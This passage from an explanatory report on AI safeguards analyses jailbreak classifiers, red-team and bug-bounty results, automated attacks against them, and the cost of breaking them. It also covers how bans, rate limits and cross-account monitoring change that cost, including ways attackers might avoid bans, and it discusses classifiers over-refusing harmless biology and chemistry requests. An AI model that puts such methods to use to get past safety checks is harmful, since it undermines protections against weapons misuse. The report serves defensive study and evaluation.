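Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published the first detailed measurements of such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, but permits explanations of school chemistry and household products.

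The developers use a language model without the usual refusal training to write requests and answers for each item on the list. They remove any refusals, then add variety by translating the examples, rewording them and adapting them to the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifiers on these examples and on harmless material from contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

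Including the permitted topics helped the classifiers avoid refusing harmless requests and also improved their robustness to attacks by over 40%. A classifier that has learned to give harmless chemistry low scores can use a lower threshold at the same false-positive rate, so it catches more attacks.

Anthropic first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one technique that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), an estimate based partly on self-reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. None of the 113 submitted reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the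 detail an unprotected model gives.

One report had seemed to succeed because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The best partial successes also depended heavily on how answers were graded. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length.

To estimate what partial success would be worth to an attacker, Sharma and colleagues imagined a weapons project with many steps, all of which have to work. They assumed that a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Their best participant's results suggested detailed answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed ones for the other 40%, which gives an average chance per step of

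$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The chance of finishing all 50 steps would fall from about 8% with an unprotected model to about two in a million with a protected one. But the calculation assumes one independent try per step. A real attacker could notice a mistake and ask again, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a version with smaller classifiers and a list that covered only chemical weapons. They chose its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives on several sets of harmless prompts below fixed limits.

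Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

These results come from different versions of the classifier, so combining them overstates what was measured. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. The version with few refusals had been tested only on generated prompts. It also covered fewer weapons, and when the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

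A public challenge in February 2025 partly filled the gap. Anthropic put a model with classifiers for chemical weapons online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four $55,000 in total.

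Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone planning a real attack might have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. The challenge shows that the defense could be broken, but not how long the same people would have needed on an ordinary account.

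### The successor

For the newer system, Cunningham and colleagues settled on a linear probe that checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. The system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe combined with a small classifier did better than a pair of classifiers and cost less. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

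The team had people attack four versions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that worked on more than five of the eight weapons questions. The last column compares the computation each version's safeguards use with the amount used in the first row.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
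|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final design with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight questions answered in even half the normal detail.

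The classifiers' overhead has clearly fallen, but the evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if discoveries were independent. At the two-stage version's rate, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is no sign of improvement. Anthropic also changed the test between the second and third versions, replacing four of the eight questions, changing the rewards and starting to give testers sample questions with their grading criteria. The classifiers weren't always guarding the same model either.

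How far the refusal rate fell depends on the starting point. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from that small sample of conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design and measured it on real traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final design refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, which the team apparently accepted in exchange for using much less compute.

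Even so, the newer system refuses very few harmless requests, and skilled people need a long time to break it. The January 2026 results are good evidence that a strong defense can be affordable without frustrating users, at least for a narrow set of weapons questions.

A jailbreak that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult but harmless science questions using two jailbreaks that had worked on the older system. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. That is some protection against a novice who can't spot the errors, but the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that an attacker could look for one that reduces accuracy less.

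The defense failed by the worst-case standard. Experts working outside the paid testing program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, and UK AISI published its automated attack a month after the paper appeared. Judged by how much effort an attack takes, the defense is still a real improvement, because ordinary testers needed many hours even for partial success and the full breaks took experts with special tools.

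### How many people a small error rate affects

A company with many users will refuse many harmless requests even at a low false-positive rate. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million harmless conversations a day. It would refuse 38,000 of them at a rate of 0.38%, and 5,000 at the newer system's rate of 0.05%. Both rates are rough guides, because the first comes from a small sample, and the second is measured per query rather than per conversation and includes justified refusals.

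Now add 1,000 attacks a day, a number chosen only for the example, and suppose that the classifier catches 95% of them. The share of flagged conversations that are really attacks is then

$$\frac{950}{950 + 38{,}000} \approx 2.4\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{950}{950 + 5{,}000} \approx 16\%$$

at the older and newer rates. Most of the people the system blocks would be innocent in both cases, simply because attackers are so rare. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, even when the classifier is good.

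The refusals also mostly affect people in a few fields. The first Constitutional Classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder, specialist one. In a sample of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping as many attacks, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve. The newer system's probe, which uses little compute, may work against this improvement, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

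### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic accepted far more false positives when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The company judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon substantial help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and it blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

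The system passes a blocked question to a less capable model to answer, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5, and tells the user. This makes a false positive less of a problem for someone with an everyday question, who may not need the stronger model, but it helps a specialist much less.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards on all subjects triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. If each conversation counts as a session, that rate would mean fewer than 500,000 triggers a day for the imaginary chatbot with 10 million daily conversations, though some of those would be real attempts at misuse. Researchers have started to study the effect on patients. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) point out that audits of medical chatbots usually look for unsafe answers and overlook harmless questions that get no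 answer.

Attackers can probe the safeguard because users can see when it triggers. In a June statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic gave this as a reason for building visible safeguards more carefully. The company was apologizing for a different Fable 5 restriction that had been hidden from users. It said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives, but it called hiding the restriction "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible.

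In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Users can now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still blocks much of virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises professional biologists on its help page not to rely on the model for research.

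The update could have reduced refusals by making the classifier better at distinguishing coursework from weapons work, which would help users without helping attackers. It could also have reduced them by using a smaller safety margin, which would make it easier for disguised requests to get through. Anthropic describes the change mainly as an improvement in the classifier, and says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests. It didn't report how many attacks the classifier missed before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction weakened security.

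## What it costs to find a working jailbreak

Cost to break is the money, queries and skilled hours someone needs to find a working jailbreak. Anthropic could have shown whether its August update weakened Fable 5's biology classifier by reporting the classifier's cost to break before and after the change. This measure can show that a defense is improving even while testers keep breaking it.

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring how hard it is to find a working jailbreak. UK AISI usually counts hours of expert work, though it counted queries for its automated attack. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts dollars. A defense can look hard to break in one unit and easy in another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare such safeguards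 across models.

### Expert hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert tested each model by looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Such a jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

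UK AISI attributes the improvement to companies' efforts, such as adding classifiers and quickly fixing reported jailbreaks. Smarter models don't seem to be the reason. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on GPQA, a specialist science exam, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

The two times don't measure quite the same thing, because only the 7 hours include the work of discovering a weakness. The expert broke the first model in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the second model required a new jailbreak. If the expert had published that jailbreak, the next attacker might have needed only minutes too. The second model was still clearly better defended, since the expert had to invent something to get past it.

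A single figure for a model can also hide weak spots. Davies describes one model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some safeguards cover only one subject, and UK AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend without frustrating ordinary users. Times also vary by provider, with some recent models taking the team about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

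By 2026, at least one company's cyber safeguards took about as long to break as the best biological safeguards had. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same time for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

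OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed one dollar per hour, that would cost over $700,000. Yet UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of the same document. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks testers reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

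Davies calls time to break a "pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason it is rough. If an expert found jailbreaks at random, on average one every seven hours, nine searches in ten would take between about 20 minutes and 21 hours. Under this assumption, the times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 40 or more only about 5% of the time, but a difference between six and seven hours would not show that one model is stronger.

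The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is searching. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks every time defenders make progress. A defense that takes seven hours to break with this year's tools may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours with last year's, in which case a graph of hours over time would understate defenders' progress.

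### Queries

UK AISI's automated attack gives the clearest measure of effort in queries, because the attacker learned only whether the classifier had flagged each query. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) say they believe it is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and the first automated attack to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI both told UK AISI that they knew of no earlier example.

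The researchers tested the result on biological misuse questions that the search had not used. A grader checked each answer for specific technical details, so the scores reflect both how many questions got past the defense and how complete the answers were.

| Target | Queries used in the search | Cost of the search | Average score | Best score in 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
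| The same, with basic prompting added | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

Without the attack, the score against Constitutional Classifiers was zero. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have qualified as universal under its bug bounty program.

Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less. At one query per second, 660,000 queries would take nearly eight days. A program could easily run for that long, but a person could not type that many queries at that rate. The number of queries is also the part of an attacker's effort that a provider can see. UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, so the search could continue even though the provider could see it.

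The $330 leaves out most of what the attack required, including the months of development and the jailbreak that people found for the main model. UK AISI says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the team's help. It adds that Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer queries and would struggle to carry out such an attack.

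Query counts are also hard to compare between studies, because they depend on how much an attacker learns from each attempt. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran against twelve defenses typically needed between 13 and 110 queries when it succeeded, but it had access to the confidence scores of the filters it attacked.

### Dollars

FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaking four companies' leading models under similar conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from published papers, public code and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The team tried all 1,500 on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

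The full test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and only those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72.

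| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The averages for Grok and Gemini are simply what the random search cost divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker who needs one jailbreak can stop at the first, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a single careful attacker would spend. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests in all. The expected cost is

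$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\left[8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8)\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of a query, and $\bar{s}$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first check. $N$ is the number of candidates, and $W$ is how many of them the attacker expects to pass both checks. $R$ is at least 1 and rises when the working jailbreaks resemble each other. If ten of them are variations on one idea, finding that idea takes longer than finding one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

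Suppose that a query costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first check, one in twenty passes both, and $R$ is 2. The attacker would use an average of 17.5 queries per candidate and expect to spend

$$0.05 \times 17.5 \times 20 \times 2 = \$35$$

The second calculation gives prices of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. An attacker who skipped the first check would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. Timm and colleagues tried many such variations, and the ranking of the models stayed the same even though the dollar amounts changed a lot.

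The ranking of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the average cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24 and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain. In the calculation for a single attacker, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains with a universal jailbreak. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar. A company deciding which safeguards to repair first would reach opposite conclusions about cyber from the two calculations.

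No candidate worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so $W$ would be zero and the cost infinite. Timm and colleagues instead set $W$ to about 3, the largest expected number of successes consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. The same reasoning gave the limit of $3/n$ for a red team whose $n$ attempts all fail. This gives a minimum cost of $14,200, the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok. The minimum depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tried, so a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it.

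That makes the gap in the headlines less precise than it sounds. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organization's press release, compares the $14,200 with Grok's $58, a ratio of about 245. The ratio for Gemini is about 51. The true ratios could be far larger if random search would never break the two stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two also can't be ranked against each other from these figures.

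### What expert guidance changes

The red-teamer who chose combinations by hand was much more successful than the program. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. At those rates, an attacker with the same experience would need one or two attempts to break Grok and two or three to break Gemini. The queries would cost very little, but FAR.AI's formula leaves out the years of practice it takes to choose combinations this well.

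The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses the random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. The expert didn't tailor the candidates to any model, so someone attacking only Gemini might do even better.

Neither method broke Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But a newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. The expert candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

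### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI uses the same techniques to set a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily found combination of them should reliably get usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers have already described and deployed defenses that work against these attacks, so a developer that fails the standard has left out protection that its competitors provide.

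Meeting the standard is weaker evidence, since the standard leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, including UK AISI's automated one. It excludes them because running such a search for every request and model would cost too much. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed a broad static test without facing these attacks, which Timm and colleagues acknowledge can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

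Some of the zeros may also be undercounts, especially in biology. FAR.AI used programs to classify answers as harmful or not, and in a sample that people checked, the programs missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request could therefore score around 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The problem may be smaller for strong jailbreaks, whose answers are presumably easier to recognize. In explosives, the programs missed 27% of successes, but the search still found universal jailbreaks.

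The test didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, so some of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI counted may be of little use to an attacker. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to recent research, this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would rank first. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, a month before Anthropic narrowed a classifier that had been blocking almost all biology questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was also cautious. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, with some inconvenience to legitimate users.

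### Where the units disagree

Converting hours into dollars shows how much the choice of unit matters. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000, or $108 an hour for 1,800 working hours. At that rate, the seven-hour jailbreak would have cost about $760 in salary, and the ten-minute one $18. A month of one specialist's time would cost over $16,000, about fifty times what UK AISI spent running its automated attack against Constitutional Classifiers.

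Even these figures may be too low, because many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. At $2 million a year, seven hours of their work would cost nearly $7,800.

The difference in effort between two attacks also depends on whether it is measured in queries or dollars. About one random candidate in sixteen was universal on Grok, so an attacker using FAR.AI's first check, with eight requests in each of five domains, would send about 640 queries before finding a universal jailbreak, plus some more to confirm it. UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers needed about a thousand times as many queries as finding a jailbreak for Grok, but cost less than six times as much.

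The difference between $58 and $330 hardly matters to an attacker with a credit card and the right software. Someone who can send only a few thousand queries before losing an account could manage the $58 attack but not the $330 one. Someone without the software could not carry out either attack at these prices. Timm and colleagues say their figures assume access to FAR.AI's tools and are better for comparing models than as absolute prices.

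The $14,200 minimum also applies only to random combinations of public techniques, and a skilled person might spend less. FAR.AI tried 1,500 candidates and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's experts had earlier developed one for its cyber safeguards in six hours, or about $650 in salary. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. However, UK AISI also kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, and Sol, the most capable model in that family, is one of the two models that FAR.AI's search couldn't break.

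Resistance to one kind of attack also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a later comparison by Gray Swan in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of successful prompt injection, 2.3% within 15 attacks. Google's previous flagship was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply. Gemini 4 Argon is newer, so the different results may be due to the model as well as the type of attack. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with few attempts would miss.

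The novice attacker in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues has just under $30,000, enough to pay the $14,200 minimum twice. The novice might still fail to find a working jailbreak, because the real cost could be much higher and most novices don't have FAR.AI's tools.

### Finding a jailbreak and using one

Developing a jailbreak method takes much more time and money than running it again. UK AISI's team needed months to produce its first automated jailbreak. Now that the program is finished, attacking a similar classifier might cost a few hundred dollars and take some days of computing. If another team releases a program like it, finding a jailbreak will become much cheaper for anyone who can run the program, even though the classifiers haven't changed.

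Using somebody else's jailbreak costs less again. A draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, rates ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. If finding a jailbreak costs $F$, applying it costs $u$, and $n$ people share it, the cost per person is

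$$\frac{F}{n} + u$$

If a specialist spends a month's salary and $330 on queries to find a jailbreak, the total is about $16,600. If the specialist then shares it with a thousand people, that is less than $17 each. In practice the others may pay nothing, because the specialist has already spent the money and can post the jailbreak for free.

A crowd can carry out a search that no single member would attempt. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants found one clear universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of combined effort, an average of only 11 hours each. If a community shares its discoveries, every member could use a jailbreak that almost none of them had the patience or skill to find.

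IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers an investigation of jailbreaking communities by Open Measures, which tracks threats on social media. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the investigation's report, says people discover jailbreaking techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They use X mainly for promotion. Many of the people involved are hobbyists who break a company's rules without committing a crime, which makes the dangerous people harder to identify.

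Copying a shared jailbreak exactly works less well than reusing its idea. FAR.AI rewrote most of the techniques it collected because it expected providers to have patched the widely circulated versions. The underlying ideas still worked on Grok and Gemini after rewording. FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some of these jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search, though turning them into a working attack takes extra skill or software.

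This is why testers hold back details. UK AISI withheld parts of its method, its code and the text of the jailbreaks, and FAR.AI removed information from its public report after sending the companies a complete version. Withholding details prevents the testers' work from making jailbreaks easier for others to find, though it can't protect a defense from someone who finds the same weakness independently.

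If a universal jailbreak becomes public, it removes most of the barrier for every user of that model until the provider patches it. During that time, a defense that took months to break protects little better than one that took ten minutes, at least against people who have seen the jailbreak. Estimates of the time and money needed to break a defense therefore apply to the first attacker. For later attackers, the useful figures are how quickly the jailbreak spreads and how long it keeps working.

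FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one company's model can try another's, so the price of getting a particular kind of help is the lowest price among the models able to give it. If all four models could assist equally well with a cyberattack, the $14,200 price of jailbreaking Anthropic's or OpenAI's model wouldn't stop an attacker who could jailbreak Grok for $24. The higher price matters more when the better-defended models can do something the others can't. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can then delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

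## How bans, rate limits and monitoring change an attacker's costs

UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers would probably have cost more than $330 on ordinary accounts, because the attacker would have had to keep replacing banned ones. The added cost depends on how often the provider flags a query, how many flags it allows before banning an account, and the price of a new account.

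### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement often begins when a classifier flags a request. Because a single flag is weak evidence, a provider has reason to wait for several flags on an account before a rule or a human reviewer acts. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the provider temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. When the incidents are serious enough, a person reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The provider also checks identities, for example through the US government's login service, to make it harder for a banned user to open another account.

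An attacker can respond by slowing down, replacing each lost account or giving up. The cost of replacing accounts is easy to model:

$$\text{cost} = Q\,c + \frac{Q f}{B}\,a$$

Here $Q$ is the number of queries, $c$ is the price of a query, and $f$ is the share of queries the provider flags. $B$ is the number of flags that leads to a ban, and $a$ is the price of a new account. The first term is the total price of the queries, and the second is the number of banned accounts times the price of replacing one.

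For UK AISI's attack, $Q$ is 660,000 and $c$ is $0.0005. Suppose the provider flags half the queries and bans an account after 100 flags, and a new account costs $10. The search then triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 3,300 accounts:

$$660{,}000 \times 0.0005 + \frac{660{,}000 \times 0.5}{100} \times 10 = 330 + 33{,}000 = \$33{,}330$$

Bans would make the attack about a hundred times as expensive. If the provider flagged only 5% of the queries, the attacker would lose 330 accounts and pay about $3,600 in all. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has less than $30,000, so the share of queries flagged determines whether the novice could pay for the attack.

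The values for $f$, $B$ and $a$ are invented. UK AISI could measure $f$ by counting the flags in its records. $f$ probably isn't tiny, because the search works by comparing queries the classifier flags with queries it lets through. The provider knows $B$, and a red team using ordinary accounts could estimate it.

The price of a new account is harder to estimate. The separate team that Clymer and colleagues propose would have to estimate it only once for a given set of identity checks. But the team can't lawfully try every method a criminal would, so it would rely on expert judgment for the illegal ones.

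### Which attackers bans affect most

Under the same assumptions, bans add a lot to the price of some of the four attacks in the table and almost nothing to others. The row for a skilled person is based on seven hours of work at about 114 queries an hour, the average rate at which testers attacked the final version of Anthropic's newer classifiers.

| Attack | Queries | Cost without bans | Added by bans if half are flagged | Added by bans if 5% are flagged |
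|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's automated search, Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| UK AISI's automated search, GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| A skilled person working for seven hours | about 800 | $760 in salary | $40 | nothing |
| FAR.AI's random search, Grok 4.5 | about 640 | $58 | $30 | nothing |

The skilled person loses at most four accounts, a minor expense compared with the salary. Bans therefore do most to deter attackers who use a program to make up for a lack of skill, provided the program needs many queries. They do little to protect a model that an attacker can break in a few hundred queries.

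Bans also hinder the search for a jailbreak far more than its later use. A jailbreak that works well triggers few flags, so an attacker can search on disposable accounts and then use what they find on a clean account.

### Rate limits and slow reviews

A rate limit makes an attack take longer. If each account may send $R$ queries a day and the attacker runs $k$ accounts at once, the search takes

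$$\text{days} = \frac{Q}{k R}$$

If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, a search of 660,000 queries takes 660 days with one account but less than a week with 100. A rate limit on its own is therefore only useful if accounts are hard to get.

Rate limits become more valuable when the provider is slow to ban. The $33,000 figure assumes that the provider bans an account the moment it reaches 100 flags, after about 200 queries. If a review takes another $T$ days, during which the account sends $r$ queries a day, the number of accounts the attacker needs is

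$$\frac{Q}{B/f + rT}$$

An account that sends one query per second can send 86,400 more in a day. With a one-day delay, the whole search would need only eight accounts, which cost $80. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would bring the number back up to 550 accounts, or $5,500. A provider that can't review flags quickly can recover some of the lost protection by limiting how many queries an account can send in the meantime.

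Patient attackers may also be able to avoid bans. If flags expire after 30 days, an attacker who stops just short of 100 flags a month never loses an account, but can send only about 200 queries a month from each one. Even with 100 accounts, the search would take 33 months, and the provider would probably have replaced the classifier by then.

### Monitoring across accounts

The model so far treats each account separately. With batch-level monitoring, a provider can notice that thousands of new accounts are sending variations on the same text, link them, and ban each new account after a few flags instead of 100. If $B$ falls to 5, the attacker in the first example needs 66,000 accounts and pays about $660,000. Even the 3,300 accounts needed at $B = 100$ would be about four times the 832 that Anthropic examined in its study of a year of cyber bans, so a search on that scale would be hard to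 hide.

Davies and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring because they doubt that judging each exchange on its own can fully prevent their attack. They suggest borrowing from cybersecurity, where defenders combine several sources of evidence and accept that some attacks will get through. According to UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures specifically against the attack.

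Researchers had already studied monitoring of this kind on image classifiers. The problem is harder there in one respect, because each altered image looks harmless and there are no flags to count. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that the service remember each account's recent images. Their system uses a neural network $E$ to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. For each new image $x$, it computes the average distance to the 50 most similar images in the account's history:

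$$\bar{d}(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert E(x) - E(x_i)\rVert_2$$

An unusually small distance between the images a user submits suggests that the user is making tiny changes to one image and watching the results, which is how most such attacks work. The service then cancels the account.

Chen and colleagues measured the defense by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker lost an average of 288 accounts per altered image with one and 6,377 with the other. Each account lasted about 51 queries, barely more than the 50 the detector needs before it can act.

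Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own system by disguising the similarity between queries. The most effective of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time and lost 97 accounts, each after about 138 queries. At $10 an account, the accounts would cost $970, compared with about $20 for the queries. The $10 is the same invented value as before, because they didn't put a price on accounts.

They calculated the time and money an attacker would need to avoid losing any accounts, assuming the attacker somehow knew which queries would trigger the detector. If the service stores images for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for the history to clear 97 times, which takes more than a year. If the service instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with unrelated images, which takes about 970,000 queries and costs around $1,500. Storing the histories would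 cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month.

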